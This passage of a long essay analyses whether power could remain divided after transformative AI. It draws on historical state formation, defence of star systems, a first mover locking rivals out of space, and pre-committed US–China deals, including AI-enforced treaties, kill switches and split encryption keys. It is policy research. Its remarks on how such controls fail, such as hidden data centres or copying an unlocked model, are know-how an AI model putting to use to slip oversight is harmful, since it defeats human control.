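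Jared Diamond popularised a related idea in 1997, that mountains and seas break Europe into separate regions while China's core is more open. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a computer model of how states form across Eurasia, using detailed data on terrain and the location of productive farmland. Terrain alone was enough to produce a divided Europe and a unified China, but differences in farmland gave the same result without it. Northern China has one large, highly productive region, and a state that controls it has a big advantage over any neighbour.

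An earlier draft, *Fractured-Land and Political Fragmentation*, called geography in this broad sense both necessary and sufficient within the model. The two statements are consistent if either terrain or farmland can produce the contrast but at least one must be present.

Geography does not explain the timing of unification well, however. The mountains were in the same places when Rome ruled much of Europe and when China was divided into warring states. Hui points out that the area Qin conquered also contained mountain ranges and great rivers, which had earlier helped independent states form there. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. The Aegean hindered Persia, but Rome used the whole Mediterranean to move troops and messages. It seems that terrain affects how hard unification is, while institutions and strategy determine whether anyone achieves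 it.

### Are states becoming fewer and larger?

Long-run data give some support to the trend Bostrom describes. The political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of empires over several thousand years and found that the largest ones tended to get larger over time. The number of independent political units has fallen enormously since most people lived in separate villages, and the anthropologist Robert Carneiro extrapolated this decline to a single world state.

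An extrapolation like this is reliable only if the decline continues at the same rate. If, for illustration, the number of units fell from 100,000 to 200 over 3,000 years, it halved about every 335 years and at that rate would reach one in roughly another 2,560 years. But the number has recently risen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mainly because colonial empires and later the Soviet Union broke up. Kaufman and colleagues cite the argument that a new norm of national self-determination was critical in ending Europe's colonial empires. No one could have predicted such a norm from Carneiro's curve.

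The last step to a world state also differs from the earlier ones. Villages joined chiefdoms and small states joined larger ones partly for protection from other groups, and fear of outsiders can hold a union together. The final merger would leave no outsiders to fear, so someone would have to impose it by force or people would have to want it for other reasons. Bostrom's arguments from technological breakthroughs and coordination problems supply such reasons, but if the case for a world state rests on those arguments, the historical trend adds little to it.

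However, the number of states is a poor measure of how power is divided among them. Most of the UN's 193 members could not resist a great power on their own. The United States has had unparalleled military power since the Soviet Union collapsed. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that this lead could last in a nuclear world, though it is likely to bring frequent conflict. Nuclear weapons may help explain why such a lead does not have to end in conquest.

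Large empires have not lasted for ever either. In a 2011 study of ancient empires, the mathematician Samuel Arbesman found that their lifespans fit an exponential distribution, the pattern that appears when the risk of collapse does not depend on age. An empire that had stood for two centuries would then be as likely to fall in the next decade as one that had stood for twenty years. MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity requires a government to become steadily safer the longer it rules. If past empires had commonly done so, a few should have lasted far longer than this pattern predicts.

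But the fall of an empire does not always restore a divided system. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, only 15 years after its final conquest. The Han dynasty rebuilt the empire with the help of the administration Qin had left behind. China broke apart more than once in later centuries and reunited each time.

### Small states in a balanced system

A balance between great powers can be dangerous for weaker states. In the eighteenth century Prussia, Russia and Austria were growing stronger and were wary of one another. They kept the balance by each taking parts of Poland, and by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state. Kaufman and colleagues describe this kind of compensation as a normal way for great powers to keep their relative positions when none is far ahead.

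The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to lose their independence because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Conquest of whole states became rare after 1945. Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest and the willingness of the United States to support it. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, a coalition led by the United States drove it out the following year.

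Small states now survive without being able to defend themselves, which gives some hope that a small group with correct values could keep enough to trade with. But these states owe much of their security to the restraint of powerful states, and a group whose claims lay between two rival powers might be taken over, as Poland was. The modern record also covers only about 80 years. Nuclear weapons, American power and growing trade could all have discouraged conquest in that time, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

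### An empire with no outsiders

Every empire in these studies had neighbours, so none of them shows how long a world empire would last. Rome and China both spent heavily on frontier defence, and outsiders still conquered part or all of each. A world empire would have no outsiders to defend against.

It would also avoid one of the mistakes that ruined Qin. After unification, the First Emperor kept expanding on several frontiers at once. His subjects had to support this expansion with taxes, forced labour and military service, and many had so little left to lose that rebellion was worth the risk. Revolts spread across the empire soon after his death. If he had had no frontiers, he would have had less reason to demand so much, and with robots he could have built roads and walls without forced labour.

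Neighbours could also strengthen an empire, since a common enemy helped hold its provinces together. Without one, generals and governors might have had less reason to obey a distant capital. The historical cases can't settle whether neighbours did more to unite empires or to break them up, because both effects were always present. If AI soldiers and officials obeyed reliably, losing a common enemy would probably weaken an empire less, while the absence of invaders would help it as much as ever.

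### Which protections would survive transformative AI

Mountains, seas and distance slowed past conquerors because armies had to march, eat and receive orders, so an empire's power weakened farther from home. AI would reduce this protection on Earth, since mountains don't slow cyberattacks and robot factories could replace troops lost on a distant front. Distance would still matter for heavy equipment, but a state that relied on an ocean for its independence would be safer if it also had weapons that could deter an attack.

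States from outside a system have repeatedly restored its balance of power. As strong states rose in the centre of Europe, first Russia and later the United States entered the contest from the system's edges. Both had large territories and populations that no European conqueror had yet reached. A system that covers the whole Earth has no outside states left to bring in. New powers could arise only within it, perhaps from a company or a region that broke away, and the leader could watch them from the start.

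Similar technology helps keep power divided only if followers can adopt it in time. AI capabilities now spread within months, far faster than administrative methods spread in ancient China. Yet Qin's rivals had 135 years between the start of its reforms and the final conquest, and all of them had tried some of the same measures. They fell behind because they had lost too many wars by the time they needed to catch up, and those losses left them fewer resources for reform. A country today could likewise have access to nearly the best models but lack the chips, factories or political will to use them. If automation threatened its officials and officers, they might delay it until the leading country was too far ahead to catch.

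The difficulty of ruling may change the most. European kings depended on mercenary captains, bankers and people who had bought their offices, any of whom could refuse, delay or steal. Obedient AI could replace them and give any government a more thorough administration than Qin's. It might also make governments easier to capture. Qin took over its neighbours' counties and tax registers largely intact, and a conqueror who seized an automated state's computers might take over its police, courts and factories in the same way.

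AI could also make conquest more profitable again. In farming societies, wealth came mainly from land, so a state that took its neighbour's fields became richer. Scholars disagree about how profitable conquest still is in modern economies, where much wealth depends on the skills and cooperation of the population. Occupied people can strike, work slowly or leave. If robots did the work, most wealth would come from energy, minerals, factories and data centres, and a conqueror could run these without the population's cooperation. Defenders could threaten to destroy the machines, as retreating armies have burned crops and blown up bridges, but this would deter only a conqueror who valued the machines more than the territory.

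## Whether space settlement would preserve a balance of power

Distance may protect territory much better in space than it would on an automated Earth. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million. Almost everything the parties would trade in the Milky Way bargain lies beyond the solar system, so a minority's prospects depend on whether it could reach a share of these resources and keep it. Even weak owners might be safe under defence-dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them.

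### Attacking another star

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defenders would have the advantage in wars between developed star systems. Its example is a war between two owners who each have a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around a star. The attacker has to send weapons or beams across light years, while the defender has a star's energy and plenty of raw material nearby. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapons need at least another century to arrive. Since it can't know what defences they will meet, it must send enough for the worst case. To gain the star, the attacker must also occupy the system after destroying the swarm, and the defender may have ships waiting outside to return and rebuild.

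The post's author guesses that attack takes five times as many resources as defence, and perhaps 20 times as many. At five to one, a defender could use a fifth of its star's output to beat an attack that used all the output of a similar star. But the owners of six such stars could together overpower the owner of a seventh. This advantage would therefore protect owners from their equals, but an empire with thousands of stars could still conquer a minority with only one. The minority would be safer if it owned a whole distant galaxy.

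Defenders would get less warning than the distances suggest. If a missile travels 100 light years at 99% of the speed of light, the light from its launch arrives only about a year before it does. At 99.9%, the warning shrinks to about five weeks. A laser gives no warning, because no signal can overtake it. A cloud of debris around a star system could absorb the first shots, but the defenders would have to maintain it permanently, even if nobody attacked.

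The most efficient structures may also be easy targets, because huge solar collectors can't dodge the way small spacecraft can. Owners might have to build something less efficient, so defence would take more resources than it appears to. Living people are more vulnerable still, since an attacker could irradiate a wide area without aiming precisely. A group whose idea of a good future requires biological humans would be harder to protect than one content with machines.

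One commenter in an online discussion of space competition thinks there is about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage, because whoever reaches a resource first can protect it with a small fraction of what it yields. The commenter also gives about a 40% chance that somebody could trigger vacuum decay, but counts this separately because doing so would not win anyone resources. If the two judgments are independent, there is about a 48% chance that stars are easy to defend and that nobody can destroy them all through vacuum decay. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* cites a lower estimate for vacuum decay, about 25%, which would raise the combined chance to about 60%. None of these figures comes from a detailed model of space warfare.

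A new colony would be much easier to attack than a developed one. According to the forum post, battles between spacecraft would probably favour the attacker, and settlers would need about 20 years to build even a primitive swarm. A second party that arrived during that time might drive out the first.

### Rules for the first division

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill notes that castles and trenches also favoured defenders until somebody found a way past them. If defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, no later invention could end that advantage. Owners could then keep their stars indefinitely unless they chose to trade them or give them away, so the first allocation would shape what followed. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A principled procedure could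 also turn out badly if its principles were mistaken.

The choice of rule could make an enormous difference to a small minority. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people are bodhisattvas with average wealth. Another 1 in 10,000 are rivals, who are ten times as rich and can launch first. Everyone else is an easygoer with no interest in distant galaxies.

| Rule for distant galaxies | Bodhisattvas' share |
|---|---|
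| First possession | close to 0 |
| Auction for money | 9% |
| Equal shares that nobody may sell | 0.01% |
| Equal shares that owners may swap for other claims in space | 50% |

In the auction, the bodhisattvas have one-eleventh of all the money bid. If everyone instead gets an equal share that can't be sold, the bodhisattvas are guaranteed a little, but almost all of distant space stays with people who have no use for it. If owners can swap shares, the bodhisattvas have as much to offer the easygoers as the rivals do. If owners could also sell their claims for cash, the rivals' wealth would matter again, and the bodhisattvas would end up with between 9% and 50%.

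Equal shares raise the same problem as equal votes, since people could copy themselves digitally to collect more. First possession could also work out well for the bodhisattvas if nobody else were trying to reach the distant galaxies.

### Reaching the galaxies first

A race for distant galaxies could begin early because launching probes would take only a small share of the Sun's energy output. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that the Sun produces enough energy in six hours to send probes to every reachable galaxy. MacAskill likewise thinks minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough. Each small craft could carry an AGI and microscopic robots, which would build an industrial base at the destination.

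Launching such a fleet would take six hours of the Sun's output, enough to cover humanity's present energy use for about 14 billion years. Today's power stations could not supply that much energy, but a party that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output could do so in 250 days.

On journeys between galaxies, speed matters more than the date of departure. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe at 99.9% of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about nine million years before a probe at 99%. A party with faster ships could therefore leave a million years late and still arrive first. But collisions with dust can destroy ships that fly too fast, so all competitors may end up with about the same top speed. A party that left a year earlier would then arrive only about a year earlier, and the two sides might fight over the new colony before either could defend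 it properly.

### A head start in the solar system

The energy for these launches would have to come from the Sun, so the contest for the galaxies may be decided within the solar system. Suppose robots can mine asteroids to build more robots, and their number doubles every month. Their number grows 4,096-fold in a year, so a rival that starts a year later with the same technology will have one robot for every 4,096 of the leader's. If both keep growing until they have used every asteroid, the rival will get about 0.02% of the material.

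A ceiling on growth could let a follower on Earth catch up once the leader stopped growing, but in the asteroid belt it would make the lead permanent, because the leader would already occupy the asteroids the follower needed. The split would depend heavily on the growth rate and the length of the lag. With monthly doubling, a four-month lag would give the leader 94% of the asteroids, and a one-month lag would give it two-thirds. If doubling took a year, even a follower a year behind would get a third.

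In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a Dyson swarm built from the planet Mercury grows more slowly. Collecting the material takes 31 years, with 99% of it collected in the last four. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* adapts the model to asteroids and estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. In that version, the first collectors increase 80-fold within four years, so a rival that noticed a $500 million project after four years would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. *3 stages* gives about a 20% chance that someone could disguise such a project as ordinary asteroid mining, and even then probably not for long.

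One reader of the post objected that anyone with self-replicating industry could also use it on Earth, and that no capable rival would wait a year before starting. Another pointed out that most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and that developing it quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could keep secret. Both points make a long, unnoticed lead less likely. A third reader suspected that growth on Earth would produce a dominant power before space mattered much.

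Even parties that started together might not stay equal. Solar collectors closer to the Sun can shade those farther out, so owners would have a reason to keep moving them inward until the heat became too great. Whoever had the most heat-resistant design could end up with most of the energy. The author thinks that about 70% of the long-term future will be decided on Earth, 30% elsewhere in the solar system, and almost none between the stars.

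### Could one country close the way to space?

All of this industry has to begin with launches from Earth. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is flying, according to the notes for a November podcast in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026).

Current data support an American lead, but not yet a 99% share of launch capacity. The Space Review counts 89 SpaceX flights in 2024 for the company's own Starlink satellites, 66% of its missions. That implies about 135 missions, roughly half of the world's orbital launches that year. The American investment firm a16z counts 14 organisations that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, four of them American and six Chinese. These figures don't measure capacity, which also depends on how much each rocket can carry. The 99% figure is therefore a forecast that depends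 on Starship's success and on how quickly others build large reusable rockets. If everyone else's capacity rose tenfold and America's stayed the same, the American share would fall from 99% to 91%.

A 99% share of launch capacity would also not keep rivals out of space by itself. A rival with self-replicating machines might need to launch only a small first batch, so the leader would have to block that rival's launches. A lead in launch capacity would matter sooner if orbit became the cheapest place to run AI, a possibility that Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* considers. Whoever controlled the rockets could then limit how much computing power everyone else had.

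In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (October 2026), Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought examine how a leader might exclude others from space. In a "soft lock-out", the leader fills useful orbits with data centres and claims the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to a follower's costs for a presence in space worth about $1 trillion. That premium of 5–7% would hardly stop a great power.

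In a "hard lock-out", the leader would put interceptors in orbit to destroy rival rockets as they climbed. The study estimates that this would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, if rivals used only today's fixed launch sites. The United States could afford that. Its planned Golden Dome missile defence includes similar interceptors and may cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

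*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, traces such interceptors to a 1961 Air Force programme and finds the present plan much like Brilliant Pebbles, which grew out of President Reagan's missile defence programme. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so it spends little time near any one launch site. If each interceptor could reach a site 1% of the time, the leader would need about 100 in orbit to stop one rocket at a given moment, and about 2,000 to stop twenty launched at once. FPRI thinks Russia and China could easily develop countermeasures.

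Rivals could launch many rockets at once, shoot down the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. Other options raised in the November podcast are jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on the leader's own launch sites. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) reports that China has already invested in anti-satellite weapons and in an orbital bombardment system meant to get past space-based defences. Interceptors that can stop any rocket might also stop nuclear missiles, so rivals would have a strong reason to attack the system before it was complete. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

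Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse give about a 10% chance that power in space will mirror power on Earth. They think it 85% likely that growth in space will give the first mover a big lead, that lock-out will add only a little, and that a well-resourced follower could still recover. They give about a 5% chance that lock-out will give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

### What the first launches would settle

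The 85% case is less reassuring for trade than for the balance of power on Earth. A follower might recover from a ten-year industrial lag, but if the leader captured a thousandth of the Sun's output during those years, it could send probes to every reachable galaxy before the follower was ready. Even if the follower then caught up at home, the leader would already have taken most of the resources they might have traded.

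The parties could claim galaxies early and decide how to use them later, after more reflection and trade, provided the probes obeyed whoever ended up with each claim. MacAskill suggests that the probes could build radio telescopes and wait for instructions, which would travel faster than the probes themselves. If a probe travelled at 99% of the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light years away, a message sent ten million years after it would arrive at the same time.

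Defence-dominance would help two sides keep to a simple exchange of territory, since neither could easily take back what it had given up. Agreements about how to use territory are harder to enforce. *A nightwatchman on every probe* imagines Earl, who lives on Earth, creating blissful minds for Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, while Andy runs copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for two million years. Defence-dominance would also protect a colony that tortured digital minds from anyone who wanted to stop it.

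As a remedy, Forethought proposes sending a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with every probe. It would enforce a few universal rules, and contracts if the parties wished, but otherwise leave colonists to govern themselves. A flaw shared by every copy would endanger all the colonies at once. The designers would also have to finish the nightwatchman before the first fast probe left, because one sent later might never catch up.

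If one ruler sent all the probes, the colonies' values might still drift apart, and distance would then protect rebels from the ruler. But the ruler could prevent that drift by sending the same AGI-enforced constitution everywhere, and no outsider would have a base from which to challenge the ruler. If several parties with comparable resources settled space, distance and local defences would protect each of them from the others. Power therefore needs to be divided before settlement begins, because a monopoly could be hard to break up once it had spread through space.

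## Agreements made in advance to share resources and power

Rivals who don't yet know which of them would win a contest for space could agree in advance on how to divide it. Each would give up its chance of taking everything in return for a guaranteed share, much as homeowners buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal of this kind between the United States and China. The two countries would have to agree before or early in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI, because a side that has clearly won no longer needs a guaranteed share.

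### What each side would accept

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of taking everything, the follower has a 20% chance, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that value rises as the square root of resources, so four times the resources are worth twice as much. If having everything is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.8 to the leader, the same as a guaranteed 64% of the resources, because √0.64 = 0.8. The gamble is worth 0.2 to the follower, the same as a guaranteed 4%. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to the gamble if the leader gets between 64% and 96% and the follower gets the rest.

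If both sides have linear values, the leader wants at least 80% and the follower at least 20%, so neither can gain from a deal unless fighting would destroy some of the resources. If a fight would destroy 10% of them, the leader can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% from fighting and the follower 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. Both then do better with any deal that gives the leader between 72% and 82%, so they are bargaining only over the 10% that a fight would destroy.

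Forethought makes a more favourable assumption, that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. In its example, the winner controls 10,000 units and the loser 1. With even odds, each side would accept as little as a guaranteed 100 units, which leaves 9,800 to divide between them. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would accept about 16% of the total.

Whether a government should prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble depends heavily on what it values. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) claims that a guaranteed four-fifths of an enormous prize is far better than an 80% chance of winning all of it. This is probably true for a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich, but it is false for one that wants as many galaxies as possible and expects to lose little in a fight.

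The two sides also have to agree roughly on the odds. If each believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64% in the square-root case and 72% in the linear case, and no division could satisfy both. Japan and Russia disagreed about their odds before they went to war in 1904. The political scientist James Fearon reports in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI company or government with a secret breakthrough would have the same reason not to reveal it.

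If the sides do agree on the odds, Forethought shows that they should expect the surplus from a deal to shrink over time. In its model, the surplus falls from 98% of all resources at even odds to 60% when one side has a 90% chance and 9% when it has a 99% chance. News might bring the odds closer to even, but the surplus this would add is smaller, on average, than the surplus lost when news moves them further from even. The leader may still want to wait for a stronger position, but the follower can respond by offering it a larger share now.

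### Why the leader might break its promise

Suppose the two sides agree that the leader will get 80%. The leader's AI then improves until the leader's chance of winning a fight is 99%. In the square-root case, the leader now needs a guaranteed share of 0.99², or 98%, to prefer peace. In the linear case, it needs 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. Both shares are above 80%, so the leader gains by breaking the deal. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it.

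| How value grows with resources | Smallest share the leader accepts at 80% odds | Largest leader's share the follower accepts at 80% odds | Smallest share the leader accepts at 99% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, nothing destroyed | 64% | 96% | 98% |
| Linear, 10% destroyed | 72% | 82% | 89% |
| Equal gain per tenfold increase | 16% | 99.9% | 91% |

The follower can foresee this. In the linear example, it can expect 18% if it fights now. If it waits, the leader will be able to take 89% by force, so the leader can't credibly promise to leave it more than 11%. The follower therefore does better by attacking now, unless the leader can irrevocably hand over about 8% of everything before the odds change. Such a transfer is hard when the prize is galaxies that nobody has reached. Bargaining can break down whenever power shifts far enough and fast enough, as Powell (2006) shows in *War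 as a Commitment Problem* using payoffs of the same form, and few shifts would be larger or faster than an intelligence explosion.

Neither side needs to be greedy or to misunderstand the other for this to happen. Fearon points out that the declining state in such a war may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, though it made Germany more willing to risk war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk that a state will attack before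 its rival can build it.

Repeated dealings often keep people honest, because someone who cheats loses later business. Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows when this fails. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim would be dead and unable to retaliate, so the loss of future cooperation doesn't deter the shooter, however long that cooperation might have lasted.

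Two sides can also reach an agreement when the prize cannot be divided. If only one side could control superintelligence, they could draw lots, with, say, an 80% chance for the leader, and avoid the losses from fighting. Powell makes this point about disputed territory. But the loser may refuse to accept the result.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, argued in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that abundance gives rivals a stronger motive to share, because when resources are about to grow enormously, a side gains far more from the growth than from taking its rival's portion. The examples above only partly support him. If Forethought's winner controlled 10 billion units instead of 10,000, a leader with a 99% chance of winning would accept as little as 79%, so it would narrowly prefer to keep the 80% deal. But in the other two cases, the percentages don't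 depend on the size of the prize, because abundance raises the value of the gamble and the guaranteed share by the same factor.

### Ways to make the deal hold

An 80% deal can survive some change in the odds. In the linear example, the leader breaks it if its chance of winning rises above 89%, and the follower breaks it if that chance falls below 78%. In the square-root example, the range is 55% to 89%. A remedy can therefore keep the odds within the range or penalize a side that breaks the deal.

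AI might enforce a treaty between two countries in much the same way as it could uphold one government's constitution. Forethought describes an arrangement in which all the police and military AI in both countries would obey the treaty, and each country would inspect the other's systems to confirm this. The inspectors would need to understand an AI's goals by examining its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably. They would also need to know that they had seen every system, because a country could use one hidden data centre to cheat while complying everywhere else.

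Each side could instead install AI that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. In the first two examples, a device that reliably destroyed a fifth of what a cheating leader won would be enough, as long as the leader couldn't switch it off first, because the leader would lose as much as it had taken from the follower. A third option is a joint military force run by AI that both sides helped design. The problem with earlier attempts at a world police force was that whoever captured the force would rule everyone else. Forethought thinks an AI-run force might be easier to protect against capture, and is more hopeful than not that some mix of these methods would work.

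Timing is a serious problem for all three. The sides need to sign while the outcome is uncertain, but AI that can reliably enforce a treaty may arrive only after one of them has pulled ahead. They could sign early and add the enforcement later, but the leader would then have to submit to enforcement just when it had the most to gain by refusing.

Shared control of the leading AI project would keep the odds from changing so much, because both sides would have the same AI. LawAI, which publishes research on law and AI, proposes that the United States and China jointly set up and run the world's best AI laboratory. It considers disarmament harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that gives up advanced AI also gives up much of its economic growth, whereas building fewer missiles frees money for other uses.

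*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) summarizes the case for early deals. In response, one reader suggested a more ambitious deal, to jointly build a single superintelligence that gives some weight to both American and Chinese values. Compromise within one agent might be easier than trade between two armed camps, and it would avoid wars and wasteful races in space. But it would also create a singleton, so any value system its designers left out would depend on their mistakes being reversible. Another reader replied that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe.

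Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The agreement includes verification because the parties don't trust one another. It is about safety and doesn't divide resources, but if it worked, it would slow the change in the odds and give the parties more time to negotiate a division.

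The leader could also keep the odds within the range by giving away some of its strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) adds this option to the standard model, in which states bargain only over the prize. When the model's two states can also trade the weapons and other assets that decide who would win, they never go to war, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. Chadefaux finds many real cases of states giving up military advantages, including the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba and France's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops 10 kilometres back from the German border.

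For AI, the obvious assets are chips, data centres and rockets. If, very crudely, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' chips, the present ratio of about nine to one would give the United States a 90% chance, slightly too high for an 80% deal to hold. Moving 5% of the combined chips to China would reduce that chance to 85%, but American export controls are meant to keep China's share down. Chips are also a poor guarantee if the decisive advantage turns out to be an algorithm, which the leader can keep secret. Chadefaux's result can fail when more than two states are involved or when one state cares more about the future than another.

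Handing over assets can create a new commitment problem. In 1939, Stalin wanted tiny islands from Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. Fearon notes that this kind of war happens only when a transfer abruptly changes the balance of power. If the parties can trade in small enough steps, each can stop as soon as the other cheats.

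In a staged exchange, the leader might hand over 1% of the chips each year while the follower opened more of its laboratories to inspection. A side that cheated would gain one year's instalment but lose all the later ones. Forethought lists three requirements for this: each side must be able to observe the other's strength, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons met these requirements fairly well, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. A sudden leap in AI could leave the first two requirements unmet at once.

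### Who would sign, and what they would divide

Most actual proposals are much more modest than a division of the universe. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. MacAskill favours an international AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He also favours rules that would delay claims in space.

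| Proposal | Who signs | What it divides | When it takes effect | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies | Part of their profits | When a company's profits pass a set share of world output | Courts |
| Intelsat-like AGI project | The United States and eight allies, then others | Ownership and votes | From the start, with new terms within five years of AGI | Members, through kill switches and encryption |
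| US–China division | Two governments | Future resources, including space | Before either side can win outright | AI systems, retaliation or a joint force |
| Delay of space claims | As many states as possible | Nothing at first | At once, or when AI or the space economy reaches a set level | Governments |

The Windfall Clause has the simplest terms. In its illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on profits from 1% to 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company whose profits equaled 5% of world output would give away about 16% of them. Signing such a promise costs a company almost nothing, because few expect to earn that much. But if the profits arrive, the company will owe enormous sums and might be too powerful for courts to make it pay.

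No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI made the best-known similar promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in and reserved the rest for its non-profit parent. It removed the limit in its 2025 restructuring. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if their value rises enough. The foundation may still become extremely rich, but OpenAI changed the promise once large profits looked likely, as one would expect given the commitment problem.

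Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is far more detailed than most proposals. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, half split equally and half by population. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Other members would ban frontier training outside the project.

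The voting rules are supposed to restrain the United States on the most important decisions, such as what goals to give the AI. These would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. But only countries can vote, so if companies bought the whole 23% and the rules counted only countries' equity, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. Its allies could then block it only through the founders' requirement.

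The project would also have physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its AI models and give each founder part of the key. An American government that seized the data centres could therefore be unable to run the models. These safeguards would not work against a government that had secretly copied an unlocked model, since it would no longer need its partners.

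Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes that the United States develop AGI jointly with a group of other countries, as it did with satellite communications through Intelsat. Forethought prefers this precedent to the Manhattan Project because AGI would be mainly a commercial technology. The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, while the other members could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought admits that the membership is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. However, a satellite network could never have given its largest owner control of the world, so Intelsat did not test whether an owner that could gain such control would keep its promises.

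MacAskill's other proposals mostly postpone the division. Forethought suggests that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Restrictions on space resources could also begin automatically, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. His shorter list, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, recommends clarifying that existing law forbids acquiring space resources simply by seizing them. A better system for allocating them could then be ready when needed. To keep autocracies from dominating after AGI, he suggests that the United States credibly promise to share benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty, which would give those countries less reason to race.

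### What has held in the past

In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world before they knew what was in it. Spain got the lands west of a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, and Portugal got those to the east. When both later claimed the Moluccas, on the other side of the globe, they drew a second line in 1529 and Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats. Neither line held exactly, as Portuguese settlers pushed far west in Brazil and Spain colonised the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side. But the two countries mostly avoided war over their overseas empires for generations. They were neighbours with many other dealings, and each had more new territory than it could occupy.

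France, England and the Netherlands had not signed, and they ignored the division once they had the ships to do so. The people already living in the divided lands had no say in it.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has held better, though it does not divide the territory. Seven of its twelve original signatories had claimed territory, and the treaty neither recognises nor cancels their claims. It bans military bases and lets members inspect one another's stations. Forethought points to a clause that allowed a review after 30 years. The signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica would be, and the chance to reconsider may have made them willing to sign. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining. No country has yet had to give up large profits to comply.

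The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as national territory. It doesn't clearly settle whether a company may mine an asteroid and keep what it extracts, but a 2015 American law allows American companies to do so. The ban on territorial claims has lasted almost 60 years, though for most of that time nobody could have profited from breaking it.

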